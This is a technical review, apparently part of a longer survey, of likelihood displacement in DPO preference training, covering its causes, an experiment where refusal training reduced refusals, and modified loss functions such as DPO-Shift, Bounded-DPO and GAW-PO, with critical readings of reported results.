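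| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes; No with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah; no |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes; Yes with a leading space |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure; Maybe, No, Never |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the probability moves to responses that are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones. In Llama, the chosen response's probability fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was benign because the model had switched to another spelling of "yes". Displacement was catastrophic in OLMo, where training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it output "Yes".

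Their explanation starts from how a model computes logits. It turns the prompt and the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding $h$. Every token $z$ has a vector of its own, the unembedding $W_z$, and its logit is the inner product $W_z^{\top} h$. Razin and colleagues treat both kinds of vector as directly trainable, which simplifies a real network. Rearranged, their formula for a single-token pair is

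$$\frac{d}{dt}\log p_w \;\propto\; (1 - p_w + p_l)\,\|h\|^2 + (W_w - \bar W)^{\top}(W_w - W_l)$$

where $\bar W$ is the average of all unembeddings, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. The term with $\|h\|^2$ is the rise that independent logits would give. The other term appears because training also moves $h$, in the direction $W_w - W_l$, and that changes every token's logit at once. It can be negative, and if it is large enough, the chosen token loses probability.

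"Yes" can gain if, for example, the unembeddings lie on a line, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" then moves $h$ in the positive direction. For each unit it moves, the logit of "Never" falls by 2 and that of "No" by 1, while that of "Yes" rises by 1. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows as intended, but probability shifts to "Yes", the opposite answer. More generally, tokens gain most when their unembeddings align with $W_w - W_l$. When the chosen and rejected tokens have similar meanings, this subtraction can remove much of what they share, leaving a direction that may have little to do with the chosen answer.

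Longer responses have a hidden embedding at every position. Let $H_w$ be the sum of these embeddings over the chosen response and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score of the pair as

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w^{\top} H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. The formula has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, but uses summed hidden embeddings instead of gradients. It leaves out coefficients that depend on the model's next-token predictions. These coefficients were mostly positive in the models and datasets examined. Computing the score takes a single forward pass over the data.

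The theory is less informative about where the probability goes when responses are long. It still depends on how each alternative's embeddings align with those of the preferred and rejected responses, but the signs of the coefficients are hard to predict, and Razin and colleagues leave the question open.

### Spillover between pairs

Training on one pair can also change the probabilities of the responses in another. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives a theory in which a DPO step raises a response's probability if the response wins more often in the data than the current model predicts. A response that appears only once, as the chosen one, has won its only comparison, so its probability should rise.

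When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the chosen response gained probability, the rejected one lost it, and unrelated responses barely changed, as the theory predicted. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also gained, although the theory did not require it. When they took one step on a whole batch of pairs, many chosen responses lost probability. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning, which let the updates from different pairs interfere with one another. The difference between the single-pair and batch results is good evidence that updates on some pairs affect the responses in others, but it does not show that similarity in meaning is the cause.

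Razin and colleagues derive how preference pairs interfere with each other when responses are a single token. If two prompts have similar hidden embeddings and the preferred token for one is the rejected token for the other, their updates oppose each other. Pairs that share no tokens can also interfere, because every update shifts the probabilities of tokens outside its own pair.

Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses may add another cause. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that DPO must make chosen responses less likely. It rests on an identity about the reference model's own responses:

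$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big] \le 0$$

Any change to the model therefore lowers the average log-probability of what the reference model would have written. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses makes the reference model write more like them, so on average they should lose probability too. But the identity averages over everything the reference model might write, and a particular set of training responses can still gain probability, so the account's "inevitably" is too strong.

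### Experiments that separate the explanations

In Razin and colleagues' experiments on one prompt, the chosen token's probability fell even though there could be no spillover between pairs and no shared endings. It also fell in base models that had not been through supervised fine-tuning. So none of these causes is necessary, although each may make displacement worse. Kim and colleagues got a different result with a single pair, but they took only one training step, while Razin and colleagues recorded the largest fall over a whole training run.

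Real preference data offer a sharper test of whether similar wording or similar hidden embeddings predict displacement. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, which measures how similar the two responses' hidden embeddings are. They took five groups of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. In OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, chosen responses gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups and lost more as the scores rose. Ranking the same data by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement. Chosen responses gained probability in almost every group, including those with the most similar wording. Small differences in wording can therefore cause displacement in a controlled setting without being a useful predictor of it in a varied dataset.

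Length may account for some of the CHES score's success. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the inner products between the hidden embeddings of chosen and rejected responses were positive, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the score. High-scoring pairs often had longer rejected responses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) concludes only that similar pairs "might contribute more than others".

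Gradient entanglement is more a general description of these explanations than an alternative to them. For a small step on one pair, the chosen response's probability falls exactly when the inner product between the chosen and rejected responses' gradients is too large. Shared endings and similar hidden embeddings can make it too large. Explaining spillover also requires the inner products between the chosen response's gradient and the gradients of other pairs.

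### Refusal training that reduced refusals

In 2024, Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can undermine safety training. They took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one.

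After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. The models had no training signal for helpfulness, so the drop was not a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. Because the models wrote the responses themselves, the result shows that starting with on-policy data does not prevent displacement.

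In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Like "No" and "Never", the two responses in these pairs had similar meanings. Lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowered the probability of the preferred one, and some of that probability shifted to answers that complied. Training only on pairs with two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs with two harmful answers.

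Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Most of these pairs contained one refusal and one harmful answer. Training with DPO on this set raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Training on a separate set of human-labelled responses from a range of models also avoided the problem. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

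Later work is consistent with parts of this account. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found little decline in the probability of chosen responses when the loss included a supervised term, but it did not test whether that probability would have fallen without the term. The persistent falls described above show that displacement continues beyond early training, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a score computed separately for each pair will miss some of the cause. The refusal experiment used two small models from 2024. Razin and colleagues do not claim that DPO always has this effect, and many developers have used DPO successfully.

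### Harmless and useful displacement

A chosen response is often just one of many good answers. If a user asks for a birthday message, a model can become less likely to write the one in the dataset and still write another good one. A chosen response may also be bad but still better than the rejected one. GPT-4o-mini judged most chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe, so making them less likely could be desirable.

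In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested whether keeping chosen responses likely makes a model better. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO and two related losses at six settings each. A reward model then compared the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with answers from other models. Models that gave chosen responses the highest probability did not reliably win more often, and neither did those with the largest gap between chosen and rejected responses. The best results often came from the middle of the range. A curve that allowed for such a peak predicted win probability with about a quarter less error than a straight line.

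Models that gave the chosen responses slightly lower probability wrote more varied text, and Shi and colleagues link this variety to better performance on unfamiliar prompts. This is a correlation across training runs, and changing a setting between runs affects more than the chosen responses' probability. The win rates also depend on how the reward model scores responses. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that every fall in that probability is a failure.

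The benefit did not extend to factual recall. On two sets of trivia and general-knowledge questions, models that kept the probability of chosen responses higher did better. Displacement is also risky in mathematics, because most alternatives to a correct response are wrong. Several studies have found that DPO tends to worsen mathematics and reasoning, and Razin and colleagues interpret this as catastrophic displacement. The same concern applies when a stronger model or a human expert wrote the chosen responses for the model to learn from.

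Shi and colleagues propose two ways to notice during training that a fall in probability has gone too far. The first is to track the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability among them. With DPO, entropy first rose as the model spread probability more evenly, then fell as probability became concentrated on particular tokens. Entropy often peaked at the same time as win probability, and its later fall is what squeezing would produce. The second is to track the total probability of those ten tokens. With one of the related losses, that total shrank while entropy kept rising, and the model's output became more random. Neither measure identifies which answers are gaining probability, so safety training also needs a direct check of whether refusals are turning into compliance.

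## Loss functions that limit the push against rejected responses

A model can reach a low DPO loss by making the rejected response very unlikely, even if the chosen response also becomes less likely. Several research groups have rewritten the loss to prevent this, mostly by changing how strongly training raises the chosen response's probability relative to how strongly it lowers the rejected one's.

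### What the DPO loss favours

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) plots the loss for a pair where the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected response 0.1. The table compares two trained models on such a pair, with $\beta = 1$.

| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses | DPO margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
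| Model 1 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.799 | 3.91 | 0.02 |
| Model 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.41 |

Model 1's margin is $\log(0.2/0.4) - \log(0.001/0.1)$, or about 3.91. Model 2's is $\log(0.8/0.4) - \log(0.1/0.1)$, or about 0.69. DPO therefore scores Model 1 as far better, even though Model 1 halved the chosen response's probability and Model 2 doubled it. Model 1 also moved probability to unlabelled responses, which now hold most of it. For any fixed probability of the chosen response, lowering the rejected response's probability further would bring the loss closer to zero.

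These numbers describe the loss surface, not the path training takes across it. Training with independent logits would never reach Model 1, but shared weights can move a real network toward it.

Cho and colleagues' second argument is less convincing. They conclude that updates become unstable because the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected response's probability contains the factor $1/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. But the gradient of the probability with respect to the model's weights contains that probability as a factor, so the two cancel. This leaves the gradient of the log-probability, multiplied by the bounded weight $\beta(1-\sigma(m))$.

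### Rewarding or protecting the chosen response

The simplest repair adds the loss from supervised fine-tuning, applied to the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO+NLL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

NLL stands for negative log-likelihood, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added term. With $\alpha = 1$, Model 1's loss rises to 1.63 and Model 2's to 0.63, which reverses their ranking. Model 1 still has the lower loss when $\alpha$ is below about 0.28.

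A value of $\alpha$ large enough to fix the ranking can also make the added term dominate training. The total weight on raising the chosen response is $\beta(1-\sigma(m)) + \alpha$. At the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, DPO contributes 0.05 at the start and the added term contributes 1. The DPO part shrinks as the margin $m$ grows, while the added term stays the same. The model is then trained mostly to imitate the chosen responses, which is a poor goal for a dataset like PKU-SafeRLHF.

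Cho and colleagues amplified the effect by training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs. With the added term, the probabilities of the chosen responses approached 1, and the model's KL divergence from the reference model reached 347, close to the 372 reached with ordinary DPO.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

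$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \lambda \max(0,\, -\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))\big)\Big]$$

The last term is zero while the chosen response's implicit reward is positive. When that reward is negative, the penalty grows in proportion to its magnitude. With $\lambda = 5$, the value that Cho and colleagues took from the original work, the penalty on Model 1 is 3.47, which lowers its margin to 0.45, below Model 2's.

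Even with the penalty, a model can reach the same margin without improving the chosen response, by lowering the rejected response's probability further. If Model 1 cut that probability from 0.001 to 0.0001, its margin would return to 2.75. And while the chosen response stays at or above its reference probability, DPO-Positive is the same as DPO.

In a toy problem with four prompts and four possible responses to each, Cho and colleagues found that DPO-Positive kept the probability of chosen responses from falling but hardly raised it. Some unlabelled responses gained probability instead. In the 100-epoch run with a language model, DPO-Positive did raise the probability of chosen responses, and its KL divergence was 240.

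### Shrinking the rejected term

*DPO-Shift* leaves the chosen response's term alone and multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Shift}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - f\, \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The part of each step that lowers the rejected response is then $f$ times as strong as the part that raises the chosen one. In the earlier example of gradient entanglement, where the inner product was 1.2, an ordinary DPO step changed the chosen log-probability by $-0.2c$. With $f = 0.8$, the change is $(1 - 0.8 \times 1.2)c$, or $+0.04c$. The rejected log-probability falls by $2.0c$ instead of $2.8c$, so the gap between the two responses widens by $2.04c$ instead of $2.6c$.

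The paper proves that this trade-off holds more generally for a single training step. Shrinking the rejected term helps the chosen response whenever the two gradients have a positive inner product. For a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B, this condition held for 71.4% of the pairs in UltraFeedback's test set. Shrinking the term slowed the growth of the margin for 81.7% of them. Setting $f$ above 1 strengthens the push against rejected responses, and at $f = 1.05$ the same model soon produced unreadable text.

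DPO-Shift barely changes which models the loss favours. With $f = 0.95$, Model 1 still beats Model 2 by 3.68 to 0.69, and the ranking reverses only when $f$ is below about 0.30. The method changes the direction of individual steps but does not remove the shortcut.

The experiments trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B on the UltraFeedback and Capybara preference datasets. As $f$ fell from 0.95 to 0.5, chosen responses became more likely, but the share of Llama's UltraFeedback test pairs with a positive margin declined. Values very close to 1 gave a better trade-off. At $f = 0.99$, the probabilities of chosen responses rose noticeably, while the share of pairs with a positive margin hardly changed.

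The benefit to the models' answers is less clear. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o scored answers to multi-turn questions out of 10, Llama scored 6.513 with DPO and 6.738 with the best DPO-Shift setting, $f = 0.9$. At $f = 0.95$ it scored 6.444, which is lower than with DPO. Of the 16 settings tested (ten fixed values of $f$ and six schedules that changed $f$ during training), seven beat DPO on Llama and three did on Qwen, while $f = 0.5$ was the worst for both. With so many settings, a small gain for the best one could easily be chance.

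Two other measures favoured DPO-Shift more strongly, but both reward similarity to the chosen responses, which the method increases. The first was perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. On chosen responses from the test set, it was 4.5 for DPO-Shift and 19.0 for DPO. The second was a head-to-head comparison by a judge model that was also given the dataset's reference answer and took closeness to it into account. DPO was the only other preference method in any of these comparisons.

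### Bounded-DPO

Cho and colleagues limit how much a model can gain from suppressing the rejected response. Their Bounded-DPO replaces the trained model's probability of that response with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

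Here $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The loss is ordinary DPO at $\lambda = 1$ and depends only on the chosen response at $\lambda = 0$. In between, the mixture cannot fall below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$, even if the model gives the rejected response zero probability. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, reducing that probability to zero adds at most $\log 2$, or about 0.69, to the margin, so any further increase has to come from making the chosen response more likely.

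This reverses the ranking in the example. Model 1's mixture is $0.5 \times 0.001 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.0505$, so its margin is $\log(0.2/0.4) - \log(0.0505/0.1)$, or about −0.01. Model 2's mixture is still 0.1 and its margin is still 0.69.

Cho and colleagues also prove a floor on the chosen response's probability:

$$\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \ge (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

In the example the floor is 0.2. Such a floor is strict for a long response, because halving a probability changes its logarithm by only 0.69, whereas a DPO margin of 3 at $\beta = 0.1$ means that the two log-probabilities have moved apart by 30. The proof assumes that training starts from the reference model, that the dataset holds a single pair and that every step lowers the loss. But real training takes noisy steps on batches of pairs, and a step that lowers the average loss can raise the loss on one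 of them, so the floor is not guaranteed for that pair.

Cho and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models for their main comparison. They trained on UltraFeedback for IFEval, a test of 541 instructions where a program can check whether the model followed each one. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they trained on about 220,000 examples from UltraInteract, a reasoning dataset.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
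|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO leads in every column, and on the smaller model's IFEval test it also beat four other losses, the best of which scored 26.57. But the leads are small. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once and reported the best combination of learning rate and training length for each loss. GSM8K's test set has about 1,300 problems, so sampling error alone is a little over one point per score, which is larger than the 0.9-point gap between Bounded-DPO and DPO-Positive. Bounded-DPO adds no training time, and in the 100-epoch run it stayed closest to the reference model, with a KL divergence of 177.

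### Balancing the two parts during training

These repairs are easier to compare through the weights they put on the two gradients. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, write the update from one pair, for any of these losses, as

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = d_w\, g_w - d_l\, g_l$$

The gradients $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the same as before, and the loss sets the weights $d_w$ and $d_l$, which Chen and colleagues call incentives. If the cosine $\rho$ of the angle between the gradients is positive, a small step keeps the chosen response from falling and the rejected response from rising when

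$$\rho\, \frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\, \frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}$$

They call this range the disentanglement band. Both responses lose probability below the band and gain probability above it. In the gradient entanglement example, the band runs from 1.2 to 3.33. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formulas above give the following ratios $d_w/d_l$. The last column assumes that the chosen response's probability has not changed.

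| Loss | Ratio at the start | Ratio once the rejected response is a tenth as likely |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 |
| Likelihood term, $\alpha = 1$ | 21 | 24 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 5$ | 1 | 1 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.8$ | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Bounded-DPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 2 | 11 |

DPO lies below the band in this example, and the likelihood term lies far above it. DPO-Positive jumps from 1 to 6 whenever the chosen response drops below its reference probability. Bounded-DPO starts inside the band and leaves it as the rejected response becomes rare. At that point a step would raise the probability of both responses, and as the rejected response recovered, the ratio would come down again.

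No choice of weights helps much when the responses are very similar. The top of the band is $1/\rho^2$ times the bottom, which is a factor of 2.8 at a cosine of 0.6 but only 1.1 at 0.95. The condition also describes a small step on one pair, so it leaves out the effect that training on one pair has on others, which contributes to likelihood displacement.

Since the gradients change throughout training, no fixed setting can keep the ratio inside the band. Chen and colleagues therefore adjust the ratio at each step, a technique they call reward calibration. They estimate $r^* = \|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. If the loss gives a ratio $r$, they multiply $d_w$ by $\sqrt{r^*/r}$ and divide $d_l$ by the same number. In the example, $r^*$ is 2 and DPO's ratio is 1. Calibration changes a step's effect on the chosen log-probability from $-0.2c$ to $+0.57c$, and on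 the rejected one from $-2.8c$ to $-1.13c$. The gap between the two grows more slowly, as with DPO-Shift.

Computing full gradient lengths takes a lot of computation, so Chen and colleagues estimate them from the model's output layer, or from its last trainable layers when most weights stay frozen, and smooth the estimates over time. With this method, a run on Mistral-7B took about 11.4 hours instead of 11. They tested calibration on Pythia, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models trained on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. After a short initial phase, calibrated runs more often kept the likelihood of the chosen response steady while that of the rejected one fell.

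An error in evaluation or reporting may explain much of the most striking benchmark gain, in which calibration raised DPO's average over six tests on Mistral-7B from 24.26 to 36.44. Almost all of the rise came from three tests: MMLU-Pro, BBH and ARC. On those tests, uncalibrated DPO has the same scores, to two decimal places, as an uncalibrated model trained with another loss, DDRO. The DDRO model scored zero on both mathematics tests, but the uncalibrated DPO model had probably not collapsed, since it solved 37.60% of GSM8K's problems, almost as many as the calibrated DPO model (38.21%).

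Calibration seems most useful for protecting runs that would otherwise go wrong, and it changed little when the uncalibrated run was sound. For the other five losses tested on Mistral-7B, the average changed by between −0.05 and +0.39 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, DPO gained 0.48 points, and the largest gain for any loss was 1.33. The standard errors on individual tests ranged from about 0.5 to 3 points. The benefit was clearer on Pythia-2.8B, where DPO's average over four tests rose from 26.91 to between 28.43 and 28.95, depending on the smoothing. The calibrated version of that model also won about 70% of comparisons on open-ended answers to AlpacaEval prompts, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge.

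### Pairs on which the reference model is wrong

The push against a rejected response sometimes fades too soon. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.1 and the rejected response 0.4. This pair is called pessimistic because the reference model gives the wrong response the higher probability. If training moves the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.3, the DPO margin at $\beta = 1$ is 0.98, and the weight on the pair has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27. The weight falls even though the rejected response is still more likely, because DPO measures the margin relative to the reference model. A loss that treated the reference model as neutral on this pair would give it a weight of 0.60.

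*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a modified loss, HyPO, to reduce this mismatch while keeping DPO's basic framework. Pushing harder against the rejected response is less risky on pessimistic pairs than on most pairs, because squeezing is worst when the rejected response is improbable, and on a pessimistic pair the rejected response is more probable than the chosen one.

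The paper compares HyPO with eight other losses on two versions of Llama-3-8B. The table shows DPO's score and the best score among the other losses in each column, with AlpacaEval win rates corrected for answer length.

| | AlpacaEval, base model | Arena-Hard, base model | AlpacaEval, instruct model | Arena-Hard, instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 23.0 | 40.9 | 31.5 |
| Strongest rival | 31.8 | 31.0 | 46.7 | 32.5 |
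| HyPO | 34.7 | 33.5 | 49.5 | 35.2 |

After HyPO, TR-DPO scores highest in every column, tied with another method in one of them. HyPO beats TR-DPO by 2.5 to 2.9 points, a much smaller lead than it has over DPO. The paper reports that HyPO's average relative improvement over DPO is 41.2%, but the average is about 31% across the four scores above and the two uncorrected AlpacaEval win rates. These results come from HyPO's own developers, and they do not show how much of the gain comes from pessimistic pairs.

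### Sparing the useful parts of a rejected response

All the losses so far treat a rejected response as a unit. But a wrong solution to a mathematics problem may contain several correct steps, and DPO lowers the probability of those too. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, give each token $t$ of the rejected response a weight $w_t$ and replace the response's implicit reward with

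$$\beta \sum_t w_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}$$

where $y_{l,<t}$ stands for the tokens before token $t$. To set the weights, they compute the gradient of each rejected token's log-probability. They take its inner product with the gradient of the paired chosen response, and again with the average gradient of all chosen responses in the dataset. The larger of the two is the token's score $s_t$. A high score means that lowering the token would work against the chosen responses, so the token gets a low weight:

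$$w_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right)$$

In one rejected answer to a chemistry question, the model copied the formulas of several oxides correctly but labeled an acidic one strongly basic. GAW-PO gave the wrong label high weights and the chemical formulas low ones. Because it divides each token's score by the largest in the response, every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. GAW-PO therefore removes at least a quarter of the push against even the worst token.

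Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and general knowledge, with three runs per method. GAW-PO averaged 41.99 and DPO 41.02. TIS-DPO, which also weights tokens, was the strongest of the six other methods, averaging 41.34. GAW-PO had the best score on eight benchmarks but fell below DPO on the other three, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where it scored 29.76 against DPO's 33.26. GAW-PO used a learning rate five times DPO's, so the loss function may not account for all of the difference between their averages.

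A second experiment gave both methods the same learning rate and varied $\beta$. At larger values of $\beta$, the two methods performed similarly. DPO performed best at around 0.02 and lost almost all its ability at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving as $\beta$ decreased and averaged 47.82 at 0.002, higher than DPO's average at any setting.

Much of that stability comes from a weaker overall push against rejected responses. As a control, Dutulescu and colleagues gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, the average under GAW-PO, which makes the loss the same as DPO-Shift with $f = 0.489$. At $\beta = 0.002$, this control had an average score of 45.73, and random weights had an average of 44.46. A similar value of $f$ gave the worst MT-Bench scores in the DPO-Shift experiments, so the best strength for the push seems to depend on the model, the data and how far $\beta$ lets the model move from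 the reference model.

The remaining 2.09 points are the evidence that the choice of which tokens to spare matters. More than half of them come from HumanEval+, a coding test on which GAW-PO scored 75.35 and uniform weights 62.40. Small changes to the method also affected that score, which fell to 63.01 when Dutulescu and colleagues sorted the chosen responses' gradients into two groups and used an average for each, but was 75.63 with four groups. On the mathematics tests, uniform weights did about as well as GAW-PO. Computing the token weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, although later runs on the same dataset can reuse them.

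## Which rejected responses are worth training on

The loss function sets how strongly training pushes against a rejected response, but the dataset's builder chooses that response. It may be an obvious failure or a near miss, and it may come from the model being trained or from a different one. Two papers from 2025 seem to disagree about how much the choice of rejected response matters. Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen responses matters much more than the quality of the rejected ones. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* claims that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if both are worse than what it already writes.

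### The density ratio on three responses

Pan and colleagues base their argument on the formula given earlier for the model that minimizes the DPO loss. The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a density ratio raised to the power $1/\beta$. This ratio is the response's share of the chosen responses divided by its share of the rejected ones. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, one good, one fair and one poor. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, and they make up 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 of the chosen responses. The table shows the optimum at $\beta = 1$ for three sets of rejected responses.

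| Rejected responses | Shares of good, fair, poor | Optimal probabilities of good, fair, poor |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly poor | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.52, 0.43, 0.05 |
| Mostly fair | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 |
| Mostly good | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.18, 0.68, 0.14 |

In the top row, the good response is three times as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones, so its weight rises from 0.20 to 0.60. The fair response's weight stays at 0.50, and the poor response's weight drops to 0.06. Dividing the three weights by their sum, 1.16, gives the optimum.

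Replacing poor rejected responses with fair ones changes the optimum only moderately. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, and the good response gets more than 99.9% of the probability in both cases. But if most of the rejected responses are good, the fair response gets 99% at the same $\beta$. So whether the dataset also rejects good answers matters much more than which bad answers it rejects. Pan and colleagues likewise point out that two sets of rejected responses lead to similar models if they differ only on answers that are rare among the chosen ones.

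Doubling a response's share of the chosen responses has the same effect as halving its share of the rejected ones, so the formula by itself does not favour the chosen side. Pan and colleagues also suggest that the chosen responses limit how good the model can become, because when $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the optimum equals the chosen distribution. At $\beta = 0.1$ that limit disappears. With the same data, the model in the example would almost always give the good response, although only 60% of the chosen responses were good.

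The formula assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently. This can be true when a separate model generates each side, but it is not true when a labeller has compared the two responses. The result also assumes that the model is flexible enough to reach the optimum and that there is enough data to define it.

Pan and colleagues present a related theorem that needs stronger assumptions. They claim that a DPO step leaves a response's probability unchanged if the response never appears in the data. The proof assumes that training can adjust each response's log-ratio separately, and it omits the requirement that probabilities sum to one. In the earlier four-response example, a step on B and D cut A's probability from 0.60 to 0.429, although A was neither chosen nor rejected. Real networks also share weights between responses, which is how likelihood displacement can favour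 unlabelled answers. The theorem is better read as a warning about coverage, because DPO has no direct signal to promote an excellent answer that is missing from the dataset.

### Changing one side of the pair

Pan and colleagues tested their claim on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. They collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with a reward model. They fixed one response in each preference pair and varied the other. The table gives averages over three runs, with AlpacaEval win rates corrected for length. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

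| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7 | 62.1 | 46.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 62.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 58.6 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 59.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 61.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 58.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 56.1 |

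Varying the chosen response changed the AlpacaEval win rate by 10.7 points, while varying the rejected response changed it by 2.9. On the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, the ranges were 5.7 and 1.7 points. On UltraFeedback, both the AlpacaEval and MMLU scores rose steadily as the rejected response got worse, although Pan and colleagues report no consistent trend.

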